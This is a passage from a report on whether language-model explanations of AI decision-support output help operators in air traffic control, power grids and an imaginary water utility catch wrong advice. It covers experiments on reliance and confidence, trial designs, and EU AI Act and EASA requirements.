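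### Advice that resembles the operator's own

In interviews after the ARTIMATION experiment, experts tended to compare the advice with their own solution and assume that their own was better. The students gave the two equal weight. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of this comparison in the MAHALO project. The researchers ran simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32.

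The controllers first solved 36 conflicts without help. Weeks later they received advice on two of them. The advice was based on the controller's own earlier solutions, those of the whole group, or an optimising program that ignored how controllers work. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds. The fullest also included a short text stating the solution and how far apart it aimed to keep the aircraft. The paper does not mention a language model.

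The source of the advice affected how far controllers agreed with it in three of the four combinations of country and conflict. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian conflict and least with it in one Swedish conflict, partly because the optimising program gave quite different advice in the two countries. The personal advice was at best a rough match for how each controller worked. It was based on six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it or how much room they left, even though the conflict was the same each time, so an operator's style may not be stable enough for a tool to copy.

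The more detailed displays had no significant overall effect, though responses tended to be less favourable as detail increased. Westin and colleagues suggest that stating the intended distance made it easier for controllers to notice that they would have chosen a different one. In one Italian conflict with the fullest display, controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimised advice typically left the distance unchanged, while those whose margin was further away changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

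This is a good argument against using acceptance to measure the quality of an explanation. Suppose the imaginary tool attributes a pump's high risk mainly to its hours since service, but the planner knows that a fitter serviced it yesterday. The planner can see that the service record is out of date and reject the alarm. The explanation has lowered acceptance by helping the planner catch an error, and a tool that gave only the risk figure might have had a higher acceptance rate.

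In the TAPAS simulations, controllers who disagreed with an instruction still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict between aircraft. This may be because a controller can judge from the radar whether the aircraft will stay apart, whatever the reason for the instruction.

### Relevance and the means to check

ARTIMATION also tried to explain predictions of take-off delays, using SHAP, LIME and DALEX. Each produced a chart with red bars for factors that lengthened the delay and green bars for those that shortened it. Controllers liked DALEX best but, as Fennedy and colleagues recount, complained that none of the three conveyed the operational relevance of the factors. Putting such a chart into words would not answer this complaint, because the text could report every bar correctly and still describe factors that controllers can't use. "Air temperature slightly raised the risk" is true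 of the imaginary pump, but it doesn't help a planner choose a repair.

An explanation's relevance also depends on whether it matches the level at which operators work. The TAPAS decision tree gave reasons for delaying individual flights, but flow managers think about sectors. They asked to see the effect on each sector and totals such as the delay saved, with the option of tracing a total back to individual flights. Valle and colleagues conclude that seeing the effect of a proposed solution before deciding was more valuable to users than an explanation. For a pump, this might mean showing how far the predicted risk would fall if the vibration reading were normal. A tester makes the same change to calculate a necessity score. However, a lower prediction does not prove that a repair would prevent the failure.

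The evidence from power grids also concerns a tool that lets operators inspect the consequences of its advice. TenneT, a Dutch transmission company, uses a program called GridOptions to suggest switching actions that would prevent overloads during the next 24 hours. It offers several strategies, with evidence for and against each, and leaves the choice to the operator. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) worked with all eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators. The paper does not mention a language model.

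They recorded three of these operators at work. Each began with an overview of the default strategy, identified the hours with overloads and opened a table of the loads on individual parts of the grid. Each then added the tool's proposed strategies to the overview, chose the best one and looked at its loads in the same way. Finally, the operators looked at a drawing of the substation to see which switches to operate, but they sometimes skipped this step because they already knew. Most of the eight air traffic controllers likewise predicted that they wouldn't look for information they thought they already had.

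GridOptions scored 91.7 out of 100 for usability and 0, the best possible score, for workload. Both scores come from those three operators, two of whom the researchers had chosen because they did very well in an earlier exercise. All eight answered a questionnaire on trust in AI tools, with an average score of 69.2, and they differed on how much transparency they needed. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no case in which the tool gave poor advice, so the scores can't show whether the evidence for and against each option helps operators reject a bad one. Researchers have studied that question directly with other kinds of reader.

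A related design study, *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* by Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, describes GridOptions as one-way assistance and proposes guidelines for tools that operators could work with in both directions. The guidelines differ by time frame because operators' needs change with the time available. If a language model answered operators' questions in such a tool, each follow-up would produce new text, and a tester would have to check that text against both the first explanation and the evidence.

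In at least one study, *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026), security experts judged text from a language model. Ten experts assessed rules that DeepSeek-R1 had generated for Snort, a program that searches network traffic for signs of attack, and they also saw explanations written by a language model. Eight of the ten were researchers or academics, so the study only partly covers people who monitor networks for a living.

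The experts rated how much the explanations helped them understand the rules, on a five-point scale. The averages were 3.10 for a network of five devices and 3.00 for networks of 10 and 18. With ten raters, one person giving a score one point higher would account for that difference. The scores were middling even after the researchers had filtered out bad explanations, so an unfiltered tool might do worse. When asked whether they would adopt a rule as it stood, the experts answered "no" more than 70% of the time.

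The experts gave higher ratings to features that let them check a rule. A tool that finds published examples of an attack scored 3.70 for usefulness, and one that tests whether Snort can run a rule scored 3.60. One expert asked for a way to try rules on samples of real attack traffic. Another noticed that a rule searched for file-sharing traffic although its description was about attempts to guess remote-login passwords. The expert caught the mismatch because the rule and the description were both on the screen. A narrated explanation that contradicts its attribution table has the same kind of fault.

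Evidence from other industries is thinner. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) reports that the nuclear industry has made limited use of language models, and tests several on the exam that US reactor operators must pass. A good mark would show that a model knows how reactors work, but not that an operator on shift could use its explanation of an alarm or notice when the explanation was wrong. None of the operator studies described here involved water or rail staff, so a water utility would need to watch its own planners at work.

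### Faults that operators' cues would miss

Across these studies, operators judged advice and explanations mainly by whether the advice agreed with their own view, whether the information was relevant to the job, whether they could check it, and whether they had time to read it. These are sensible habits for busy people, but most of them help an operator judge the decision rather than the explanation, and a correct decision can come with a false explanation.

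| Cue | Fault it could reveal in the imaginary pump's explanation | Fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with own view | A main reason that contradicts what the planner knows about the pump | A false reason that the planner expected |
| Relevance | A list of factors that no repair could change | A repairable factor that had no effect on the decision |
| Checkability | A wrong reading or direction, if the attribution table is next to the text | Attributions that misdescribe the decision model |
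| Time | An explanation too long to use before the planner must act | Any error that takes longer to check than the planner has |

Agreement is the riskiest of these cues because explainers tend to make errors that sound right, like the plausible falsehoods that Van den Bulck and colleagues found. If recently serviced pumps fail more often at the imaginary utility, a planner may accept a false statement that recent service lowered the risk and distrust a correct statement that it raised the risk. People also use agreement to decide when to stop reading. All ten explanations in the earlier example put vibration first, so a planner who already suspected vibration might never reach the false claim about inlet pressure at the end of one of them.

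Similarly, "Motor temperature raised the risk" would seem relevant to a fitter because it gives them something to inspect, even if the decision model ignored motor temperature. An omitted factor is even harder to notice. The self-explanation in the earlier example left out inlet pressure, and nothing in its text would prompt a planner to ask about it.

Checking is the strongest cue, but operators can check an explanation only against the evidence on the screen. A planner with the attribution table can find where an explanation reverses the direction of a factor's effect, but only a test with changed inputs can show whether the cited factors influenced the decision. In the TAPAS simulations, the researchers made the prototype malfunction, and the controllers noticed each time and took over. Controllers can see an unsolved conflict on the radar, but they can't see there that the reason given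 for a sound decision is false.

Operators can use the other cues only as far as time allows. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency includes appropriate timing in its definition of explainability. Controllers asked for keywords, a "Why?" button and the option of switching explanations off. A shorter explanation is easier to check, but it has less room for the factors that would show the planner something was wrong.

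None of the four cues can reveal inconsistency, because a reader normally sees only one run. If inlet pressure lowered the risk but one explanation in ten has it raising the risk, the planner who gets that explanation can't compare it with the other nine, and it reads just as smoothly. Over several weeks, the planner will see different reasons for different alarms, but this would happen with a good explainer too, since pumps fail for different reasons. Two planners who opened the same alarm separately might notice a mismatch if they compared their explanations. Otherwise, only someone who deliberately repeats the request will find it.

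## Testing whether explanations help people catch wrong decisions

A trial can show whether explanations help people catch wrong decisions only if some of the decisions are wrong. For the imaginary water utility, the tester could use past alarms whose outcomes are known, including false alarms where fitters opened the pump and found nothing wrong. Real mistakes are better test material than invented ones because they come with the explanations the tool wrote when it was wrong.

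### What a sound trial needs

Planners read each alarm and decide whether to accept it. What they see depends on the condition:

- the sensor readings alone;
- the readings, the risk score and the attribution table;
- the readings, score and table, plus a *placebo explanation*, which has the usual length and style but no useful information about the alarm;
- the readings, score and table, plus the real explanation.

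The readings-only condition shows how well planners do without an explanation. Comparing the real explanation with the placebo separates the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of having more text to read. Each alarm should appear in every condition, with different planners seeing it in each, so that no condition gets an easier set of alarms.

The main outcome is appropriate reliance, measured by the share of right advice that planners accept and the share of wrong advice they accept. Suppose planners make 100 decisions in each of two conditions, and the imaginary tool is right in 60 of the 100 in each.

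| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 45 of 60 (75%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 16 of 40 (40%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 69 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Average confidence in wrong decisions (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The explanations made planners more willing to accept any advice and more confident in their mistakes. Overall accuracy was the same, so a tester who measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the explanations had no effect.

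Overall accuracy also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If the tool were right 95% of the time and planners behaved in the same way, explanations would raise their accuracy from 74% to 83% and seem successful. But planners would still accept 55% of the wrong advice, up from 40% without explanations. Whether the gain in accuracy justifies this depends on how much harm a missed error does, and the tester can judge that only by knowing separately how often planners accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

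Confidence needs to be measured separately from accuracy because it can rise when accuracy does not, as it did for Hong and Roth's participants. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment that separately measures how often people follow the advice, how often they are right, and whether they are more confident when they are right. It also varies the tone of the explanations from neutral to extremely persuasive. The researchers predicted that persuasive text would increase reliance and that confidence would match accuracy best with neutral text. A utility could add a similar comparison, since a small edit to the prompt can change the tone of every explanation.

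### Puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how people use a model's answers. Two used visual puzzles in which the solver finds the missing panel in a grid of shapes.

In the first experiment, 27 people solved up to 16 puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose an answer, then saw the model's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either a heat map or text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could change their answer after each step.

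| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy improved because of the model's answer, which did not raise their confidence. This design needs few participants because it compares each person with themselves. As in Hong and Roth's experiment, though, some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same question again.

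The second experiment put 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten puzzles. One group worked alone. The others saw a model's answers, which were right for six puzzles and wrong for four. Cohen and colleagues counted a *recovery* when someone rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one. People who saw a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the model's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the model's probability for each option.

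An earlier version of the paper described this gap as part of a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations increase confidence and reliance without improving decisions. The August 2026 revision is more cautious and reports that recovery did not differ significantly across the four groups that saw a model's answers (p = .055). The percentages represent 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80, because each group had 20 people who each saw four wrong answers.

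The comparison has two other weaknesses. The groups saw different puzzles and mistakes from different models. Claude supplied the answers shown with written explanations, while DCNet, a neural network for solving such puzzles, supplied the answers shown with probabilities. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to spot. The comparison also doesn't show that explanations were worse than no help at all, because the other group saw probabilities.

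Accuracy was 24.6% for people working alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% for the groups given a model's answers, with no significant difference among those groups. The model alone would have scored 60%. Cohen and colleagues then calculated how accurate a simple rule for choosing between the person's answer and the model's would have been. The rule took the model's answer when the model's top probability was more than 10 percentage points above its next highest, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, but this figure reuses the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities, so the rule still needs its own trial.

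Written explanations did much better in the third experiment. Eighty people answered logic questions from the entrance test for US law schools, with help from ChatGPT-5, which again gave the right answer six times out of ten.

| Shown with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Written explanation from the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
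| Written explanation from an expert source | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations made people more likely both to accept its right answers and to correct its wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. The group that saw these explanations was more accurate than every other group, and the differences were statistically significant. The result for correcting wrong answers is less certain because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, probably through a copying error. Even the best group left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

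The earlier version of the paper suggests that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual puzzles, where people have to turn the words back into shapes. The content of the explanations may also have mattered. ChatGPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about each of the four options, so anyone who doubted its choice could read about the alternatives and check them against the question. An explanation that only defends the decision to inspect pump 7 gives a planner less to check. A version that also gives the evidence against an inspection would be worth testing.

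Probabilities helped little with the law questions, where ChatGPT-5 usually stated a very high probability whether it was right or wrong. Likewise, the imaginary pump's risk score of 0.82 can help planners catch errors only if the tool's scores tend to look less certain when they are wrong.

### Language models in place of people

Lukassen and colleagues tested narrated explanations on a wider range of tasks, using the household electricity forecasts described earlier. Language models stood in for human readers and made all 2,730 judgments in the five experiments, so the results are about how language models respond to explanations.

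In the comparisons below, the judges had the same inputs and attributions with and without the explanation. In the fourth task, the explanations came only with the solved examples.

| Judge's task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would move if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
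| Estimate the error for a new week after seeing five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Flag a forecast based on tampered inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that explanations are useless. For the task with solved examples, the results were compatible with anything from a 25% reduction in the odds of a correct answer to more than a fourfold increase.

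The placebo was an explanation of a different week. Accuracy with this text was 45.8%, close to accuracy with the real explanation and with no explanation. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. That is plausible, but the increases are small, and the one for the placebo just missed statistical significance (p = .051). In the other experiments, adding an explanation barely changed confidence. A text about the wrong week is also misleading, not just uninformative, so a trial with planners might add a neutral placebo, such as a paragraph on how the tool calculates risk.

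In the last two rows, which matter most, judges with an explanation missed more of the tampered forecasts but also called more normal forecasts reliable. Like the imaginary planners, they became more willing to accept forecasts of both kinds. The tampering had made winter consumption look low and summer consumption look high, and the explainers described the resulting attributions as if nothing were wrong. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation. For pump 7, a simple program could compare each sensor reading with its normal range and display "vibration reading outside usual range" above the text, so the warning would appear even if the explainer played down the problem.

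The researchers suspect that people might be more easily reassured than these judges, but they might also be less easily reassured. Models matched people poorly in Hong and Roth's experiment, which is a reason not to assume either. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment with people, by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations increased acceptance of wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of people and AI.

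### Two results in favour of explanations

In *LLM4Trust*, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether one member of a network should trust another, with and without explanations from a language model. The paper reports that the explanations improved accuracy by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%. These averages combine cases in which the model was right with cases in which it was wrong. If it was right on most questions, the volunteers could have improved by following it. An explanation also tends to reveal the model's answer, so a fair comparison has to show that answer in both conditions.

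Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to check plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. GPT-4o's plans were right half the time, and each person judged two plans in each condition. The average number of correct judgments rose from 1.52 out of 2 without an explanation to 1.76 with one (p = .020).

A sound trial needs this mixture of right and wrong plans, but the explanations stated whether each plan was right. For example, one explanation stated that the plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move a particular ball. The researchers wrote the explanations, so these verdicts were always correct. In the condition without explanations, people had to judge the plan before learning whether it was right. The result therefore shows the value of a reliable checker that identifies the mistake, though people still got 12%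 of the judgments wrong with its help. The trial did not test explanations in which a system defends its own plan.

Chen and colleagues also let people request a revised plan. After the revision, trust averaged 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the basic planner, but people made an average of 1.38 correct judgments, compared with 1.52. Neither difference was significant, but a tester should watch for higher trust combined with fewer correct judgments when a tool offers to "try again".

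Larger studies often measure only opinions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts explaining automated decisions, with and without text from GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, with the largest gains among people who had seen the fewest such charts. More trust is an improvement only when the decisions are trustworthy. Ratings can reveal some errors. In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) had software professionals rate explanations of test cases, and one that contained an invented claim scored poorly for correctness and usefulness. But a reader can dislike an explanation and still accept the decision, so a trial has to record both how readers rate the explanation and whether they accept the decision.

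### Contradictions within an explanation

An explanation that contradicts itself gives the reader a reason to doubt it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

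| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

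Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, but they still agreed with 69.7% of them, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent.

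Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so other features of those three questions may have contributed. The contradictory texts also contained the facts readers needed to work out the right answer, such as the population figures. By contrast, a planner who read "vibration is the main cause" followed by "vibration lowered the risk" would know that something was wrong but couldn't tell which statement was correct. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often contradictions would make people reject good advice.

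When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source link had an accuracy of 37.0%, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. They also spent longer on the question, an average of 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. A planner may likewise ignore a link to the service record, which is a reason to put the key evidence on the same screen as the explanation.

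### Showing several answers from one model

In an earlier study of 16 people using ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues observed that some participants became suspicious and asked more questions when its answer changed. Others became more confident after seeing the same answer several times.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested a display that shows this variation. Nineteen people, nearly all graduate students, saw one answer from GPT-4, ten answers side by side, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted. The number of answers had no significant effect on ratings of trust or workload. The study could have missed an effect because it had so few people, divided among four different questions. It also did not measure whether the display helped people catch errors.

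The interviews are more informative, because people interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways. One participant concluded from the conflicting answers that the model had "no idea what it's talking about", while another thought that varied answers showed how much the model knew. One person said that when the main answer stayed the same, they would assume it was correct without checking anywhere else.

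A model's answers to the same question can agree and still be wrong. One question described three women, one of whom was the oldest child in her family, and asked which of them had an elder brother. Of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight begin by naming the oldest child, who can't have an elder brother. Two of those eight then contradict themselves and identify the right woman. A display reporting that eight out of ten answers agreed would have made the wrong answer look well supported.

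### Whether planners should see disagreement

The case for showing disagreement between runs depends on what varies. In the narrated pump tool, the risk score stays the same. If one explanation in ten attributes higher risk to inlet pressure, that is the explainer's mistake and adds no information about the pump. Software can check the explanation against the attribution table and block it, so the planner doesn't have to resolve the conflict. When a language model makes the decision itself, the decision can vary too. If 27 of 30 runs return "inspect now" and three return "wait", the decision is less settled than a single answer suggests, and a planner could reasonably want to know that.

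Reading several explanations takes time that operators may not have. Swoopes and colleagues allowed up to two minutes for reading one answer and four minutes for ten plain ones. These are limits, not measured reading times, but they give a rough idea of the extra time needed. If the imaginary planner handles 40 alarms a day, two extra minutes per alarm would add 80 minutes. An air traffic controller who wants keywords and an off switch is unlikely to read ten paragraphs during a conflict.

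The software could take less of the planner's time by generating five explanations in the background, showing one, and displaying an alert only when the decision or the main reason differs among them. If this happened for one alarm in ten, and each alert took two minutes to read, the planner would spend eight minutes a day reading alerts. The utility would pay for five times as many explanations, but the software can generate them at the same time, so they need not delay the alarm much.

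The alert has to ignore harmless variation. If each run names "vibration" as the main reason with probability 0.60 and "heat" with probability 0.40, five runs would disagree 91% of the time, and planners would soon learn to dismiss the alert. When the two attributions are nearly equal, it would be better to state that in the explanation. The software should also avoid displaying agreement, because a label such as "5 of 5 explanations agree" could reassure planners when every run makes the same error.

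No experiment described here has tested such an alert with operators, so the utility should add it to its trial as another condition. The alert is useful if planners reject more of the wrong advice and still accept the right advice. If they reject more of both, the alert has only made them more suspicious of the tool.

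## Deciding what an explanation may be used for

A tool with mixed test results may be good enough for one job and unsafe for another. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, holds that the more an organisation relies on an AI tool's output without checking it, the more evidence it needs that the output is right. If someone fully and independently verifies everything the tool produces, the tool may need no formal qualification. The same principle suits explanations.

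### Matching uses to tests

| Use | Tests to pass | Intolerable failure | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background reading | Comparison with the attribution table | A recurring error that teaches a false rule | Examples that an engineer has corrected |
| Sorting alarms | The same comparison, repeated runs, robustness and changed inputs | A false main reason that sends an urgent alarm to the wrong person | Risk score and attribution table |
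| Written record | Comparison with the table for every record, and changed inputs | An account that differs from the evidence or from what the operator saw | Template |
| Accepting or overriding an action | All of the above and a trial with readers | Text that makes wrong advice harder to recognise | Readings, score and table, with no explanation |

Nobody acts directly on an example used to train staff, so a single error does little harm. But a trainee who repeatedly reads that recent servicing lowers the risk, when it raises the risk at the imaginary utility, will repeat the mistake in live work. An engineer can prevent this by correcting a fixed set of examples, and the tool then needs no further testing for this use. The examples should stay off the alarm screen, because planners who see an explanation next to a live alarm will probably use it to judge the alarm.

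The risk score alone can rank alarms by urgency. An explanation helps with sorting only when the reason determines who gets the alarm, for example a mechanic for vibration or an electrician for motor temperature. In that case, the main reason has to stay the same across runs and be an input that actually affected the score.

A template is the better choice for written records from the start, because a supervisor reading a record months later benefits more from consistent wording than from fluent prose. The record should name the attribution method so that readers don't mistake a SHAP value for a measured cause.

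Deciding whether to accept or override an action is the most demanding use of an explanation, because an accurate explanation can still persuade people to accept a wrong decision. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and agencies from six other countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for organisations whose computers control physical equipment. The guidance advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such settings. An operator who shuts down a plant because a language model's explanation was persuasive has come close to letting the model make the decision.

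Self-explanations have fewer fallbacks. Without attributions, the system can't produce the table or a template based on it, so the operator gets the decision and the raw readings.

### One decision for the imaginary pump tool

Suppose the imaginary utility wants planners to read the narrated explanation while deciding whether to accept an alarm. It also wants to use the explanation's main reason to choose which fitter to send. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the results are invented.

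| Test | Illustrative threshold | Imaginary result |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs on each of 300 recent alarms | Same main reason in all five runs for at least 95% of alarms | 97%, pass |
| Changed pump label and row order | Agreement no lower than between unchanged runs | No detectable fall, pass |
| One text per alarm, read against its table | No reversed directions in 300 texts | None, pass |
| Main reason's reading replaced with a healthy pump's | Risk falls further than for any uncited input in at least 90% of alarms | 93%, pass |
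| Trial with planners | Planners get better at telling right alarms from false ones | They do not, fail |

A utility can choose thresholds by converting percentages into numbers of alarms. If a test finds no errors in 300 texts, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, by the formula used earlier for contradictions. At 40 alarms a day, that is up to 12 explanations a month with a reversed direction. The utility might tolerate this when the explanation helps choose which fitter to send, because the fitter will take new readings on arrival, but it should be less tolerant when the explanation helps decide whether to send anyone.

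The trial result comes from the imaginary planners in the previous section. With explanations, they accepted more correct alarms and more false ones, and the gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 35 percentage points to 30.

A manager might still like this result, because missing a pump failure usually costs far more than a wasted visit. But if the difference is that large, the utility could inspect after every alarm and miss none of the failures the tool detects. The explanation is worth showing at this stage only if it helps planners tell true alarms from false ones.

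With 100 decisions in each condition, the true change in the gap could be anything from a fall of 31 points to a rise of 21, so the trial doesn't prove that the explanations did harm. The utility should still refuse this use until there is evidence of a benefit. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point rise would need roughly 1,400 decisions in each condition, even if every decision were independent. Few utilities could run a trial that large, so leaving the explanation out is the sensible default.

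The utility therefore approves the tool for choosing a fitter and rejects it for judging alarms. Planners judge alarms using the readings, risk score and attribution table. The explanation appears on the work order only after the planner has approved an inspection. If a program finds that the explanation contradicts the table, the work order shows the template instead.

### Keeping the approval current

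The approval covers only the version that the utility tested. To trace later problems, the utility needs a record of the text each reader saw, along with the other items in the earlier logging table. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning also asks developers to record how the system and its user interacted, so that investigators can reconstruct events before an accident. For the imaginary pump tool, this could mean logging whether the fitter opened the explanation and what they did next, since an explanation that nobody opened can't have influenced the repair.

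When the explainer, prompt or server software changes, the tester should redo the repeated runs, robustness tests and comparisons with the table. When the decision model is retrained, the tester should also repeat the tests with changed inputs. If the utility has approved explanations for accepting or overriding actions, a new trial with readers is needed when the explanations change noticeably in length, tone or content.

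FINOS's *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, part of a risk framework for financial firms, warns that variation between runs makes regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change) unreliable. The tester can address this with the same kind of control as in the robustness tests, if the utility has saved repeated runs from the old version. Contracts can also help. CISA recommends that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and that operators decide when to switch AI features off.

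Saved cases can't cover conditions that arise later, such as a new make of pump, so the utility also has to check live explanations. A program can compare every explanation with its table, and an engineer can read a random few to find errors the program missed and causes the explainer added. If 5% of explanations contain such an error or added cause, a weekly sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one of them.

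Live cases can also show how well planners are judging alarms. Fitters' reports identify which accepted alarms were false, but rejected alarms produce no reports. The utility needs to inspect a small random sample of rejected alarms to estimate how many were real.

CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. The imaginary utility might switch every work order to the template as soon as a fitter receives an explanation with one reversed direction. It would restore the generated text only after finding the cause and repeating the tests.

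### What the rules require

Neither the CISA guidance nor the EU AI Act's main articles on transparency, human oversight and the right to an explanation require anyone to measure whether explanations are consistent or faithful. The AI Act's strictest duties, which cover "high-risk" systems, do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

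Many explanation tools will fall outside these duties. Annex III covers infrastructure AI only if it is a "safety component", and the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 define that term narrowly. The guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI pressure sensor in a water network as in scope, and a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines as out of scope because separate safety systems keep working without it.

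According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a tool that detects maintenance needs can also be a safety component if ignoring those needs could directly compromise the infrastructure. The operator must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The imaginary pump tool would probably be out of scope if it only helped schedule repairs, but it might be in scope if the utility depended on it to prevent a dangerous failure.

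The examples for electricity grids are harder to apply because one tool could fit two of them. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but software that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not. Systems in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. An operator that adds a language-model explainer to an old alarm system should ask whether the addition counts as a significant change.

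The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out the transparency duties for high-risk systems. Providers must make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it, called deployers, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, including the metrics, and its robustness, but they need to describe any ability to explain the output only "where applicable". A provider could therefore report how often its failure predictions are right without testing any of its explanations.

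Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. Awareness is a weak standard, since a planner can know about this tendency and still accept a false alarm. Testing for compliance would be a natural next step for any authority, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses how to do it.

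More specific tests may come from harmonised standards, and companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions that significantly affect them. The European Commission's *Article 86* page confirms that the right does not cover systems under point 2 of Annex III, the critical infrastructure category. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the exempt systems as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Articles 13 and 14 still apply to those systems. The right would not help a planner even if it covered them, because it belongs to the person affected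 by a decision. AlgoSoc notes that where data protection law already gives that person a right to an explanation, that law applies instead of Article 86.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the postponement covers the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers. The postponement does not mention Article 86, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unclear how anyone can use it before the classification rules take effect.

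In aviation, EASA's definition of explainability, which Fennedy and colleagues quote, calls for "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. "Reliable" could include both consistency and faithfulness, but the definition does not specify how to measure either.

EASA's 2024 concept paper has nine objectives on explainability for developers, authorities and investigators. Among other things, developers should identify who needs an explanation, document the methods that will provide it, indicate the level of confidence in the system's output, and monitor whether inputs stay within the range where its performance is assured. None of the nine includes a test of consistency or faithfulness. Explanations for end users have separate objectives, which an aviation developer would also need to check. The framework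 is still changing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and published a proposed new version of the concept paper in June 2026.

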